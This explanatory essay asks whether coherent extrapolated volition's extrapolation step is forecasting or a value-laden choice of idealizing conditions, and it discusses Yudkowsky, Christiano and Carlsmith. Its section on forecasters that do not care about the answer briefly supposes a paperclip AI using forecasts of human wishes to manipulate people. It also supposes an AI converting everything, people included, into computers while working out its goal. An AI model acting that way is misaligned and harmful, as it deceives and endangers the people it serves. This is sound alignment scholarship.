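# Is the extrapolation step of coherent extrapolated volition a prediction task?

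## What coherent extrapolated volition asks a machine to compute

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal about what a very capable artificial intelligence (AI) should aim at. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set it out in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Roughly, the AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer, so far as those wishes agree. Yudkowsky wanted to avoid two simpler plans. An AI that granted people's stated wishes would also carry out their mistakes, and an AI that followed a list of moral principles would lock in its programmers' mistakes.

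He later restated the idea in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article on the reference site Arbital. There he recommends it for the second advanced AI at the earliest, after a first one with a more limited task. Writers on AI still contrast their own proposals with it. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI and human flourishing, counts CEV among its forerunners but does not assume that flourishing extrapolates to one coherent endpoint. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue for training AI to fixed standards of competence, accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and discuss CEV as one of six objections to their view.

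The extrapolation step is working out what people would want if they were improved in these ways. This looks like an unusually hard forecasting problem, and a machine might become very good at forecasting. But somebody also has to specify which improvements to imagine, and it is much less clear that being better at forecasting would help with that. Is the extrapolation step entirely a prediction task, or does it include a choice about values that can't be settled by any amount of predictive skill?

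### Fred and the diamond

Fred must choose between two boxes, A and B, one of which contains a diamond. He wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but a helper knows that it is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's "volition" is to get box B, even though he asks for box A.

Yudkowsky gives four accounts of why handing Fred box A, as he asked, would not help him. Fred would be disappointed on opening it. He would predictably look back and wish he had chosen box B. He wanted the box with the diamond all along, and "box A" was only his guess at which one that was. And he would have chosen B if he had known where the diamond was. These accounts concern, respectively, his happiness, his later regret, a desire he already has, and a choice he would make with better information. They agree in this case, but the diamond example gives no guidance for cases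 where they disagree, such as when a person is happy with something she would never have chosen had she known all about it.

People extrapolate in this way all the time. In Arbital's example, someone goes to fetch orange juice for a friend, finds only lemonade, and brings that instead. They have imagined what the friend would want if the friend knew what was in the refrigerator. We barely notice this step because the better-informed friend is so similar to the real one.

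The step becomes visible with a harder question. Suppose that Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and that the helper wants to know what Fred's volition has to say about the code of a powerful AI. Fred would need years of education, as well as answers to moral questions that he does not yet know how to ask. Slightly different histories would produce different educated Freds, who would probably write different programs, and today's Fred might not recognise any of them. (He does have some wishes that apply already. He would not want an AI to turn the solar system into paperclips, even if he has never seen a paperclip.)

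Yudkowsky uses three terms for problems with an extrapolation. "Spread" is the degree to which an extrapolated volition is unpredictable, random or intractable. Fred may have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow because of quantum chance, facts that nobody knows, or a calculation too long to carry out. A better predictor could reduce the spread from the last two causes, but not from quantum chance. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the volition to Fred as he is now. At a short distance, he would readily agree. At a medium distance, he would need long education and argument before the answer looked obvious in retrospect, and at a long distance, he would find it incomprehensible. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when Fred would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he did not. Yudkowsky called all three quantities ad hoc and expected to replace them.

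The distance between our present selves and our extrapolated wishes is a separate matter from how accurately an AI predicts those wishes. In Yudkowsky's example, our far-future selves have an 80% chance of placing a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we cannot grasp. He doubted that this would be a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now. Raising the 80% to 100% would improve the forecast but would not settle how far the AI should defer to a wish that the people concerned cannot understand.

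### The definition and the procedure

The 2004 definition of CEV is a single sentence, which Yudkowsky offers "in poetic terms" and then explains clause by clause. CEV is what we would wish under these conditions:

- "knew more": people have the relevant facts, such as which box contains the diamond.
- "thought faster": they have had longer to think, or think with better brains, so that someone who planned to reach a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks now sees an easier way.
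- "were more the people we wished we were": they have changed the parts of themselves that they would change if they could.
- "had grown up farther together": they have matured in each other's company, and not "alone in a padded cell".
- "where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges": where the future hangs on decisions that humanity has yet to make, the AI leaves the options open.
- "where our wishes cohere rather than interfere": the AI acts on wishes that many people hold firmly and few firmly oppose, and a strong preference of 10% may offset a weak one of 60%.
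- "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated": only those desires and traits count that a person would want to count.
- "interpreted as we wish that interpreted": the procedure can rewrite or replace itself.

The idealizing conditions are the clauses about knowledge, thought, character and company. They describe changes to imagine in a person before asking what that person wants, and most of the dispute about prediction concerns them. The clauses about convergence and coherence specify what the AI does with the results.

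Nobody can read a volition directly off a person, so Yudkowsky needs a procedure to construe one, which he calls a dynamic. It takes in a readout of Fred's brain, or an approximate model of his mind, along with other things the AI knows, such as where the diamond is. It then does "something complicated", in Yudkowsky's words, and outputs a construal of Fred's volition. Programmers have to write the initial dynamic, though a better one may later replace it.

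He also warns that calling a process a volition-extrapolating dynamic does not make it one. A programmer could give that name to a process that simulates replacing Fred with a potted plant and decodes the waving of its leaves.

### Two tasks in one expression

Some notation keeps the parts of a dynamic separate. Let *m* be a person's present mind, and let *C* be the idealizing conditions. The extrapolated self, *E(m, C)*, is the mind that results when *m* changes as the conditions require. A reading rule, *R*, picks out the feature of that mind which counts as the person's volition: its choice, say, or its advice to the present self. The volition is then

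*R(E(m, C))*.

In the diamond case, *m* is Fred standing before the boxes, wanting the diamond and believing it is in box A. *C* is the single change of telling him where it is. *E(m, C)* is Fred once he knows, *R* returns the box he picks, and the value of the whole expression is "box B". A specification is a full choice of *C* and *R* that is precise enough to give the expression a definite value or a definite spread of values.

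Written this way, the extrapolation step contains two tasks. One is to choose *C* and *R*, and the other is to evaluate the expression once they are fixed. In the example of Fred and the boxes, choosing *C* and *R* takes no effort because nobody would seriously propose a different choice, so the whole step seems to consist of evaluating the expression.

In the potted plant example, *C* turns Fred into a plant and *R* decodes the leaves. A good enough physicist could forecast those leaves as closely as chance allows, but the forecast would not be worth having, because it is not about anything Fred could be said to want. The specification therefore fails for some reason other than poor prediction. Yudkowsky remarks that Fred would object to it. That may well be the right response, but it relies on Fred's opinion of the procedure, which is different from the procedure's output.

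### Three positions

The dispute depends on the meaning of "normative". Finlay (2024) lists "ought", "value" and "reasons" among the terms that philosophers have studied under that heading. A question is normative if it concerns what people ought to do, value or believe, and descriptive if it concerns what is or would be the case. What Fred would want with better information is therefore a descriptive question, even though it is about wanting. Which information an AI ought to give the imagined Fred before consulting him seems to be a normative question.

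Finlay also distinguishes "robust" normativity from a "merely formal" kind. The rules of a game are a standard example of the formal kind because they determine which moves are legal without giving anyone a reason to play. Similarly, once programmers adopt a specification with a particular *C* and *R*, some output is correct by that standard, but this is not yet a reason for an AI to act on it.

One position holds that the extrapolation step is a forecast. When a correspondent asked Yudkowsky how anyone could extrapolate what we would think if we knew more, he described a detailed model of each person's mind, rather than a search for trends in the wishes of past and present humans. The AI would use the model to estimate what the person would think after real changes, such as gaining new knowledge, sitting and thinking for a year, or growing up for fifty years. He wrote that the key is to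 pose the problem so that estimating its solution becomes "a question of simple fact, to which simple Bayesian intelligence suffices". (Bayesian intelligence here means the ability to revise probabilities correctly given evidence.) Other descriptions use similar verbs. The wiki of LessWrong, a discussion forum, describes an AI that "would predict" what an idealized version of us would want. Tarleton (2010), in a paper also titled *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposes a system that would "discover" the goals we would, on reflection, want AIs to have.

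This position is attractive because it gives an AI a definite task. Programmers have to give a machine what Arbital calls "an actual computable question"; they cannot simply tell it to compute what is right. People may also find it easier to agree on such a question than on its answer. Two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron can both accept an AI that weighs the evidence by sound rules, and people with different moral views might likewise accept an AI that forecasts what they would all come to want.

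Yudkowsky's answer to his correspondent only partly supports the forecast position. He says that finding the answer should be a matter of simple fact once someone has set up the question in the right way. This claim is about the first task and doesn't make setting up the question a matter of simple fact too. He acknowledges this elsewhere in the same essay: "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision."

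Another argument for prediction treats CEV as a way of finding out what is valuable rather than a theory of what makes it valuable. In a 2012 post, Luke Muehlhauser and a co-author who signed as crazy88 called CEV "an epistemic rather than a metaphysical proposal". If something beyond the procedure settles what is valuable for Fred, then some conditions will track it more reliably than others, and one could choose between them on that basis. This helps only if such a thing exists and the AI can tell when it has found it.

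The rival position is that the choice of conditions is normative. Arbital's article says that terms like "know more" seem "complicated and value-laden", but it does not thereby concede the rival position. The remark appears in a list of engineering difficulties, and the article suggests an AI that learns what its programmers mean by such terms instead of relying on a formal definition. Whether a machine can learn the meaning of "know more" is a separate question from whether anything makes one meaning the right one.

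*On the limits of idealized values*, a 2021 essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, gives a fuller argument. He points out that suitable interventions on your current brain could turn you into someone who cares only about eating bricks, so something has to determine which processes count as idealization. Among conditions that might not depend on a person's own attitudes, he finds full information the most compelling. He thinks that adding vivid imagination, empathy or a cool head brings in "object-level value judgments" that the facts do not supply. In his view, even an accurate forecast of how a process would change someone does not settle whether she should trust that process.

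The history of CEV modestly supports the view that the conditions of extrapolation don't come from prediction. The 2004 essay has four conditions, while Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* gives three directions of extrapolation for an individual: more knowledge, consideration of more arguments, and greater self-knowledge with some added self-control. None of these corresponds to growing up together. The difference may be only a change of presentation, or a result of treating individuals one at a time. But if the conditions came from prediction, one would expect the change to be presented as a finding about how minds behave, and nobody presents it that way.

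A third position lets people's own wishes determine the conditions *C*. The clauses "more the people we wished we were" and "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" suggest this approach, and when another correspondent proposed relying on the wisest individuals, Yudkowsky asked how the dynamic could know what is "wiser" except by looking at a person's own judgment of wisdom. If this works, the programmers no longer choose *C*, which becomes another fact about *m* for the AI to predict. But the AI needs some procedure for finding out what those wishes are, and Yudkowsky concedes that "one cannot bootstrap from a vacuum". Carlsmith sees problems with basing the procedure on either a person's present attitudes or their idealized ones. Kazeev and Phan would object for a different reason. They hold that an AI's accuracy should be judged against reality, whatever people prefer. They are writing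 about how to train AI systems, but the same reasoning would require applying "knew more" even to a person who would rather not know.

### What would settle the question

Suppose an AI could forecast perfectly, apart from quantum chance. Given Fred's mind, it could make a table with a row for every specification, showing the volition, or the spread of volitions, that results. The strongest form of the forecast position is true if the AI could also work out, from this table and the other facts, which row it ought to act on.

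That might happen in several ways. All the serious candidates might give the same answer, as the four accounts of Fred's mistake do, so the choice among them would make no difference. Fred's present wishes might single out one row. A correct account of what "valuable" means might also single one out, leaving no further choice to anyone who understood the word. To rule out all of these, a defender of the normative position needs two specifications that could both fairly be said to capture what Fred wants but give different answers, with no further fact about Fred, the world or the meaning of words that favours either.

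The LessWrong wiki lists the main problems with CEV as the great difficulty of implementing it and the possibility that human values do not converge. Both are serious problems for anyone who wants to build it, but whether a complete table would leave a choice open does not depend on whether an AI is capable enough to fill it in. Because the table also includes the potted plant, someone has to decide which candidates are serious even if all the serious ones agree.

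## Predicting an idealized mind once the conditions are fixed

Suppose programmers have chosen one row of the table, with its idealizing conditions *C* and reading rule *R* written out in full. The AI then has to find the value of *R(E(m, C))*. This part of CEV looks most like forecasting, and there is a strong case that it is only forecasting.

### Why an AI could forecast moral opinions

An engineer can work out whether a bridge would hold a truck that will never cross it, because the answer depends on the steel and the load. Similarly, what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was depends on his brain and on what he learns. Yudkowsky applies this reasoning to moral opinions too. When someone says that we should care about love or fairness, there is a physical explanation of how their brain produced that statement. He insists that this does not make love or fairness any less valuable.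 If moral opinions have causes, we can use a good enough model of those causes to predict how the opinions would change.

An AI could therefore predict the result of a moral argument without having a moral view of its own. In an example from Arbital, someone wants revenge on the Capulet family, but a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations would change their mind. To predict this, the AI needs to know how that person reacts to such arguments, but not whether revenge is wrong. So the predictive reading can cover any change of mind, whether the person would describe it as correcting a factual mistake or making a moral discovery.

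Yudkowsky also considered the possibility that human moral judgement depends on something no machine can model. In that case, he expected the AI to discover that it couldn't predict people's moral judgements, and the project to fail "early, visibly, and harmlessly". This counts in favour of the predictive reading, because it means programmers can test one of its main assumptions. But they can test it only on judgements people actually make, and CEV is about judgements people would make after changes nobody has undergone.

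### Three meanings of "prediction"

People use the word "prediction" for at least three tasks. The first is forecasting the actual future. An AI might forecast what most people will want in 2126, and anyone alive then could check. The second is forecasting a counterfactual, or what would happen if something were different. An example is what Fred would choose if someone told him where the diamond was, when nobody actually tells him. The third is computing a fully defined function, such as the one that gives the thousandth prime number. The answer is 7,919 regardless of what happens in the world, and people may be unsure of it only because they haven't done enough calculation.

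Arbital's article gives two reasons why CEV should not have the AI predict what people will actually think in a thousand years and act on that now, even if they will be wiser by then.

The AI's own actions would alter the future it was trying to forecast. Suppose it predicts that people will come to love cheesecake, then fills the world with cheesecake and so raises generations who love it. The prediction was correct, but a prediction that people would love opera might have been just as correct if the AI had acted on that instead. The question of what people will want has no single answer until someone specifies what the AI will do. Yudkowsky ran into a version of this problem in 2004. CEV's output would be one of the main forces shaping the future, and he was still looking for an order of evaluation that would prevent an infinite recursion.

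The other reason to prefer a counterfactual forecast is that the future could go wrong by accident even if the AI did nothing. In Arbital's example, people try to modify their own brains and mistakenly leave themselves in a state of bliss. An AI could correctly forecast that this would happen and that the blissful people would ask for no changes. But their wishes don't seem to be the ones an AI should follow. Arbital's slogan is "Every improvement is a change, but not every change is an improvement." The reason is a good one, but it relies on a judgement that the accident would be a mistake and not a form of growth, and that judgement doesn't come from forecasting.

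CEV therefore requires a counterfactual forecast. The more fully someone specifies the counterfactual, the closer the forecast comes to computing a defined function.

### From one mind to a percentage

Among the practices that Yudkowsky thinks later generations might condemn is keeping chimpanzees in cages. Take the proposition that this practice is wrong. His procedure for extrapolating humanity's opinion of it would go roughly as follows:

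1. The AI models Fred's mind in as much detail as the question needs.
2. It works out how the model would change if somebody inserted new knowledge into it, such as facts about chimpanzees.
3. It works out what Fred would think after sitting down with the question for a year.
4. It works out what he would think after growing up for fifty more years, in contact with other people who were growing up too.
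5. It does the same for everyone else, and for the different ways in which events might have gone, and reports how the opinions are distributed.

The AI doesn't have to carry out these steps literally. They define the answer it is trying to approximate, and it can use any method to do so. Many details of Fred's mind might only add to the spread, or make no difference once the AI had considered everyone else. Yudkowsky allows that very crude models, based on little information about each person, might be enough to predict some aspects of the result.

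In his example of a possible output, the AI is 99% confident that a perfect extrapolation would show between 78% and 82% of people agreeing with some proposition. The figure of about 80% describes disagreement between people, since about one in five would not agree. The range from 78% to 82% describes how precisely the AI can estimate the share who would agree, and the 99% is its confidence that the true share lies within that range. This is different from an 80% chance that humanity as a whole would agree.

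Why might a forecast about billions of people be more reliable than a forecast about one? Suppose that the AI gives each of eight billion people an 80% chance of agreeing, and that these chances are independent, like separate rolls of a die. The standard deviation of the share who agree is then

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 8,000,000,000) ≈ 0.0000045,

or less than a thousandth of a percentage point. The AI would know almost nothing about whether Fred agrees, beyond the 80%, and yet it would know the overall share almost exactly.

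The range in Yudkowsky's example is far wider than this, about as wide as the 99% margin of error from a random poll of 2,650 people. Nearly all of the remaining uncertainty must therefore come from things that affect many people at once. The AI's models might all contain the same mistake about how humans respond to a certain kind of argument. Or a single persuasive book, written in some versions of the fifty years and not in others, might move everybody's opinions in the same direction. Averaging over many people doesn't remove such errors. They matter more under the condition that people grow up together, because each person's opinions can then influence everyone else's. Yudkowsky thinks that real social interaction is probably intractable to predict, though no more so than an individual volition. He may be right, but the advantage of predicting whole populations is smaller than it would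 be if people were independent.

More computing power and better approximations would reduce the spread that comes from calculations too long to carry out, but not the spread that comes from quantum chance, as with Fred's banana. Because of that chance, there may be no definite answer even in principle, and a perfect predictor would report only the correct distribution.

Ethics may also limit how accurately an AI can predict individuals, because a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person might itself be a person, with experiences that matter. Yudkowsky wanted to rule such simulations out and accepted this possible limit on accuracy. He worried more that the restriction might bias the results, or prevent the AI from predicting what people would decide about which simulations are sentient. The programmers would have to give the AI at least a provisional answer to that question before it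 made the forecast, because the answer would determine which calculations the forecast could use.

### Christiano's attempt to leave only computation

Yudkowsky describes his procedure in ordinary language, and a phrase like "growing up for fifty years" could mean many things. In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano tried to write down a goal precisely enough that working out what it implied would be a matter of computation. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI a method of finding out what to value, instead of a list of values. Christiano didn't consider his proposal an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI, but he thought it was the first precise goal that would not obviously have terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions.

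The definition starts from one person instead of all of humanity. It uses the simplest mathematical model that fits data collected from this person's brain. It places the modelled person in an imaginary environment with unlimited computing power, where they can spend a very long time working out what the AI should do. The process outputs a number, *U*, and the AI's goal is to make *U* as high as possible.

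*formalizing value extrapolation*, a LessWrong discussion of the proposal, explains how a single number could express a person's considered values. The people inside the imaginary environment can use their computers to simulate the AI, including its reasoning. They can then make the number high if the AI behaves as they want, for instance by replacing itself with a better-designed agent. An AI trying to get a high number has to work out what they would reward.

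In the expression *R(E(m, C))*, *m* is the fitted model, *C* is the imaginary environment, and *R* takes the number at the end. The definition completely fixes the expression's value, *U*. A blog post, *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), compares *U* to the number of primes below 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰, which is easy to define but which nobody could find by counting.

Mathematicians can't count those primes, but they can estimate very accurately how many there are, which makes the comparison more favourable to Christiano than it might appear. The prime number theorem implies that about one in 9 × 10²⁹ of the numbers in that range is prime. Similarly, a participant in *formalizing value extrapolation* points out that an AI could follow the imaginary process's verdict without running the process, by reasoning about what the verdict was likely to be. Christiano argued that even a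 rough understanding of *U* would rule out some actions. People can guess that the modelled person would disapprove of torture, so an AI that reasons as well as they do could too.

Another participant objected that a precise definition doesn't guarantee that an AI can reason about it in this way. Suppose the brain data in the definition were replaced with a cryptographic hash, a short code that identifies the data uniquely for practical purposes but from which nobody can feasibly recover them. The definition would then begin with an instruction to search through all possible data until something matches the code. It would still define the same *U*, but the AI could no longer work out from the definition that *U* counts against torture, because it wouldn't know whose brain the definition was about. Two definitions can therefore have the same value even though only one of them can be used by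 a realistic predictor. This problem comes from limited computing power, so it wouldn't affect the perfect predictor of the previous section.

To turn the task into a computation, Christiano had to settle several matters in advance:

- **Whose mind to model.** Participants in the discussion worried that a "village fool" would fail at the task, and they had no way of knowing how intelligent the person would have to be.
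- **How to model it.** The definition needs a standard of simplicity for comparing models, and someone has to decide what the model should cover. The author of *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* is less charitable when hungry, which is a reason to leave hunger out. But the capacity to go hungry may also be part of what makes people sympathize with each other.
- **What surroundings to give the person.** These include the computer, any company or entertainment, and how much the person can change.
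- **When the process ends.** The blog post complains that the proposal replaces the question of what is right and wrong with the question of how long to run the simulation.
- **What to read off at the end.** The AI adopts the number that comes out, and not, say, the person's level of happiness or their opinion halfway through.

None of these choices is a prediction. In *What is paul-boxing?*, a later exchange about the proposal, Christiano summarizes its more important half as seeing what a person would do in a particular "favorable" environment. The word "favorable" covers most of the choices on this list. Any definition precise enough to compute has to contain such choices, so it would be unfair to treat them as a mistake, and Christiano's definition made them explicit.

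He answers a different worry, that minds are too fragile to specify because a small error in a simulation would ruin it. He argues that if a small error leads to bad predictions, observing the person will quickly expose the error, which makes it easier to single out the right model of *m*. This reply works because there is a real person to observe. It doesn't apply to *C*, since no observation of the person would expose an error in the choice of environment.

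One concern raised on LessWrong was that somebody shut away in the environment for decades to answer a moral question might become resentful and give a wrong answer out of spite. Christiano answered that people with unlimited computing power would probably start by making their surroundings pleasant and creating a community to work with. He accepted, however, that their values might change in other ways. For example, they would realize that they were in a hypothetical situation, and he thought that this would change his own views about the moral importance of hypothetical people. Others suggested that early decisions about the environment might have large effects on later ones, or that the person might create an attractive companion and never answer the question.

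A perfect computation of *U* would include all of these developments. If the modelled person would become spiteful, then the correct value of *U* is the one that the spiteful person would produce. The programmers could then change the environment, but they would do so because they didn't trust that answer, not because the AI had computed it wrongly.

### How would anyone score the forecast?

Forecasters usually improve by comparing their forecasts with what happened. A common way to score a rain forecast is to count rain as 1 and no rain as 0, subtract that number from the stated probability, and square the result. If the forecaster gave a 70% chance of rain, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 when it rains and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 when it does not. Lower scores are better, and over hundreds of days a good forecaster will have a lower average than a bad one.

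For CEV, there is no outcome to put into the formula. Nobody will ever meet the Fred who knew more and had fifty extra years to grow up. We could try to produce him by educating the real Fred for fifty years, but the AI would need its answer long before then, and he would be only one of the many people Fred might have become. Even in a simple experiment, the same person can't both hear an argument and not hear it. Experimenters get around this by randomly assigning people to groups and comparing the averages, which gives good evidence about the argument's average effect but much weaker evidence about its effect on any particular person.

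The best available test is to score the AI on short extrapolations and then trust it on longer ones. For example, it could predict how people will change their minds after reading a set of documents for a week, and the experimenters could check the prediction by having them read the documents. This test would be worth doing, but it would not show which of two AIs to prefer if they did equally well on it and disagreed about what would happen after fifty years. An error too small to notice in a week could also grow over a longer period.

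Yudkowsky suggests a different kind of check, a "Last Judge" who would look at the extrapolated outcome and approve or reject it. This might prevent a disaster, but it wouldn't measure the forecast's accuracy. He points out that people from 1800 would have been horrified by many things about the year 2000, including some that we regard as moral progress. If the judge is horrified, the forecast may be wrong, or it may be a correct forecast of values that the judge doesn't share yet. Approval wouldn't show that the forecast is correct either, since an AI could win it by predicting that our views will never change.

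A defender of the predictive reading can accept all this. Nobody will ever find out how many fish were in the Thames at noon on some day in 1800, but that doesn't make the number a matter of values. I think this is right. If a forecast is hard to score, we have reason to distrust the forecaster, but the question can still have a factual answer. Without outcomes, though, one kind of mistake is harder to notice. If two AIs disagree about Fred after fifty years, one of them may be making an error, or they may have filled in the description of those fifty years differently, and there is no outcome to help us tell which.

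### What a survey of real people would test

Researchers can score an AI on how well it predicts what real people say now, but not what idealized people would say. For example, they could interview 1,000 people at length, give each transcript to a language model (an AI trained on large amounts of text), and ask it to answer survey questions as that person would. The participants would answer the same questions themselves, then again two weeks later.

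Suppose the model matches the participants' answers 60% of the time, and the participants repeat their own earlier answers 80% of the time. The researchers might divide the first figure by the second and report a "normalized" accuracy of 75%. To measure how much the interviews helped, they would also have to test a model given only each person's age, sex and similar facts.

This 75% would be normalized by people's consistency with themselves, so it wouldn't be the share of answers the model got right. Nor is that consistency really an upper limit on how well a model could do. Suppose someone answers "yes" to a question on 90% of occasions, at random. Two of their answers will match only 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a model that always predicted "yes" would be right 90% of the time. The normalized figure could therefore make the model look closer to the best possible performance than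 it is.

Matching people's answers is also easier than telling people apart. A model that gave everyone the most popular answer to each question might match a large share of the participants, but it would not predict how one person differs from another. The researchers would learn more about how well the model predicts individuals by checking whether its answers vary from person to person as the real answers do.

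Even a perfect score on such a test would show only that the AI can predict what people say now, or nearly now. Most of the extrapolation would remain untested, because none of the participants would have learned a great deal, thought for a year or changed their character. In the notation used here, the test covers the model of *m*, with almost nothing in *C*.

*Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya, Turan and colleagues, 2023), a paper on using AI to help institutions follow the public's wishes, describes a more ambitious target. It defines a person's will as their final, deliberate judgements about all possible futures, and represents the will of humanity as a matrix with a row for each person. Nobody could ask every person about every future, so completing the matrix would take a lot of prediction. But the judgements in it belong to people as they are when the will is measured.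 Konya and colleagues don't require anyone to know more or be wiser first, and they decline to restrict the matrix to judgements that are coherent or that result from collective deliberation. An AI could therefore fill in the matrix correctly without extrapolating anyone in Yudkowsky's sense.

A closer test would record people's opinions, have a model predict how deliberation will change them, and then hold the deliberation. The experimenters should score the model on whether it correctly predicts who will change their mind and in which direction, because if nine people in ten keep the same opinion, a model that always predicts no change will be right 90% of the time. Good results would be evidence that AIs can forecast *E(m, C)* for modest conditions, such as a weekend of discussion with balanced information, although the experimenters would still have had to decide what information was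 balanced.

### A forecaster that doesn't care about the answer

Suppose future systems pass every such test. Would an AI that could tell what people would want on reflection also want to give it to them?

There is no obvious reason why predicting what people would want under idealized conditions would require caring about them. Someone selling an empty box needs to know what the buyer hopes to find inside, and will do better if they can also predict how angry the buyer will be when they open it. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would have similar reasons to understand people. It could use a forecast of their considered wishes to work out who would resist it, what arguments would win them over, and which promises they would believe. If it had the same abilities and data as an AI that cared about people, it could make the same predictions, but it would act on them differently.

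As the Capulet example showed, an AI can predict that an argument will move somebody without being moved by it. This is an attraction of the predictive reading, because the AI can extrapolate people's moral opinions without first settling the moral questions. It also means that a correct forecast gives the AI no motive to act on it. Perhaps most people couldn't understand human values that thoroughly without coming to share them, because they already have human emotions that an argument can appeal to. But the predictive reading doesn't support the same claim about AI.

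Supporters of CEV can accept this. In their proposals, the AI acts on the forecast because its programmers give it the goal of doing whatever the procedure recommends. However, participants in *formalizing value extrapolation* noticed a danger in the period before the AI knows what that is. An AI with Christiano's goal would start out not knowing the value of *U* in any detail. To find out, it might decide to convert everything within reach into computers, including the people whose wishes it would eventually have tried to satisfy. One participant called such a system an "eventually-Friendly AI". Another thought it would probably realize early on that it should avoid doing damage. That reply depends on the AI having a rough forecast of people's wishes from the start, and on its programmers having already made its goal depend on those wishes.

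## Knowing more: which facts, in what order and in what form

"Knew more" seems to need less judgement about values than the other idealizing conditions, because telling people true things doesn't look like imposing anything on them. If programmers can write any part of *C* without taking a side on what people ought to want, it should be this part.

### Correcting a mistake about means

Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, begins with a thirsty man who would no longer want the liquid in his glass if he learned that it was poison. Another man wants to see someone hanged, but would stop wanting this if he learned that the person was the defence attorney and not the accused. A philosopher thinks of becoming a lifeguard until he hears that lifeguards earn less than philosophers. In each case the person keeps the same end, such as quenching his thirst or earning more,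 and changes his mind only about how to achieve it.

In the comments on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, the LessWrong post by Muehlhauser and crazy88, Yudkowsky explained how an AI could deal with such cases. Suppose Fred is about to drink a glass of bleach because he thinks it is water. An accurate model of Fred predicts that he will drink it. But if the AI can separate what Fred ultimately values from what he believes, it can replace his beliefs with its own and recompute his decision.

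In the standard theory of rational choice, Fred picks the action *a* with the highest expected value,

Σ *P(o | a) U(o)*,

where *P(o | a)* is how likely he thinks the outcome *o* is if he does *a*, and *U(o)* is how much he values that outcome. Let drinking water be worth 10 to him, drinking bleach −1,000, and leaving the glass alone 0. If he thinks there is one chance in 10,000 that the glass contains bleach, drinking has an expected value of 0.9999 × 10 − 0.0001 × 1,000, or about 9.9, so he drinks. The AI knows that it is bleach. With the AI's *P* and Fred's own *U*, drinking is worth −1,000, and the corrected Fred leaves the glass alone.

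The order in which Fred learns the facts makes no difference here. A reasoner who follows the rules of probability multiplies the odds by some factor for each independent piece of evidence, and the order of multiplication doesn't change the result. If a smell of chlorine multiplies the odds of bleach by 50 and a warning label multiplies them by 200, Fred's odds go from 1 in 10,000 to about even, whichever he notices first. The form of the warning doesn't matter either, provided he understands it. So as long as *U* stays fixed, "knew more" is a matter of prediction.

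Keeping *U* fixed is easy for some imaginary agents. Carlsmith describes a robot called Clippy, whose programmers have written "maximize paperclips!" in a particular slot in its design. They could make Clippy far better informed and check that the slot still contains the same words. Carlsmith assumes that people have no such slot, and that their beliefs, values and habits of thought are tangled together. Yudkowsky accepts something close to this, saying in the same comments that an accurate model of human decisions would be very messy. He suspects that giving the model better facts would not be enough to get coherent values out of it. So when information changes what a person chooses, an AI may have no separate record of the person's ends that it could use to check whether those ends have changed too.

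### When information changes the end

Carlsmith lists eight cases that make idealizing attractive, and only one of them is a straightforward mistake about means. In that case, Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a robot that feels nothing. Among the others, Cindy would give up one moral theory for another if she learned more about its odd implications. Denny is about to buy a grand piano, but would give the $10,000 to a malaria charity if he vividly imagined the lives it would save. Harriet has a sadistic desire to see her co-worker fail, and wishes she didn't.

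Carlsmith sometimes wonders whether too much of idealizing's appeal comes from cases like Alfred's. People may accept it because they think of it as the familiar practice of correcting mistakes about means, and then apply it to people like Cindy and Harriet, where it has to do something else. Loeb's examples fit this suspicion, since he offers them as changes that seem obviously for the better, and all of them are about means. Cindy's change of mind may also be an improvement, but our confidence about the poison is not evidence that it is.

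It can be hard to tell which sort of change has taken place. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, another forum post, compares a hunter-gatherer who wants to kill many animals and become chief with a computer scientist who wants to settle a question about cellular automata. With a different education, the same man might have been either. The post concludes that knowledge changes people's ends, and that there is no set of values a person "really" wants. One reader replied that these goals were only means all along. On this view, mathematicians pursue a proof because they want an interesting puzzle or the status that comes from publishing, and the hunter may well want much the same.

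This could be true of some hunters, and an AI could test it by predicting whether the man would still want to hunt if he had the tribe's admiration without hunting. But the reply becomes easier to make as the description of the end becomes vaguer. If the hunter's end is described as "an absorbing activity", almost any later change in him counts as finding a new means, including changes that would horrify him now. The AI would need a rule for how broadly to describe people's ends, and the hunter's actual and predicted behaviour might fit several descriptions equally well.

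Programmers could avoid the difficulty by letting "knew more" correct only mistakes about means, but CEV would then lose much of its purpose. Arbital gives the example of the Ancient Greeks telling a superintelligence to promote personal virtues, including a glorious death in battle, as the sort of mistake to avoid. If the Greeks valued such a death as an end, information about means would not have changed that. For CEV to avoid such mistakes, "knew more" has to include information that can change people's ends.

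### Full-information accounts of a person's good

Philosophers had studied this kind of idealization long before anyone proposed it for AI. On a full-information account, what is good for a person depends on what that person would want if fully informed. Muehlhauser and crazy88 trace the idea to Henry Sidgwick in 1874. Its best-known recent defenders are Richard Brandt and Peter Railton. Brandt asked in 1979 which desires would survive what he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly and vividly considers all the relevant available information. On Railton's 1986 version, a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he considered his actual situation with full and vivid information and made no errors of reasoning.

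Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, reconstructs how the accounts became so demanding. The simplest proposal is that something is good for me if I desire it. This fails when I want a drug and don't know about its long-term effects. So we might ask what I would want if I were fully informed about the drug. But I could still choose badly if I knew nothing about the alternatives, or couldn't understand what I was told. Even understanding may not be enough, because to choose between two films I need to know how each would affect me, and perhaps only someone who has seen them knows that. After these revisions, the informed version of me is rational and more intelligent than I am, and has experienced every life available to me.

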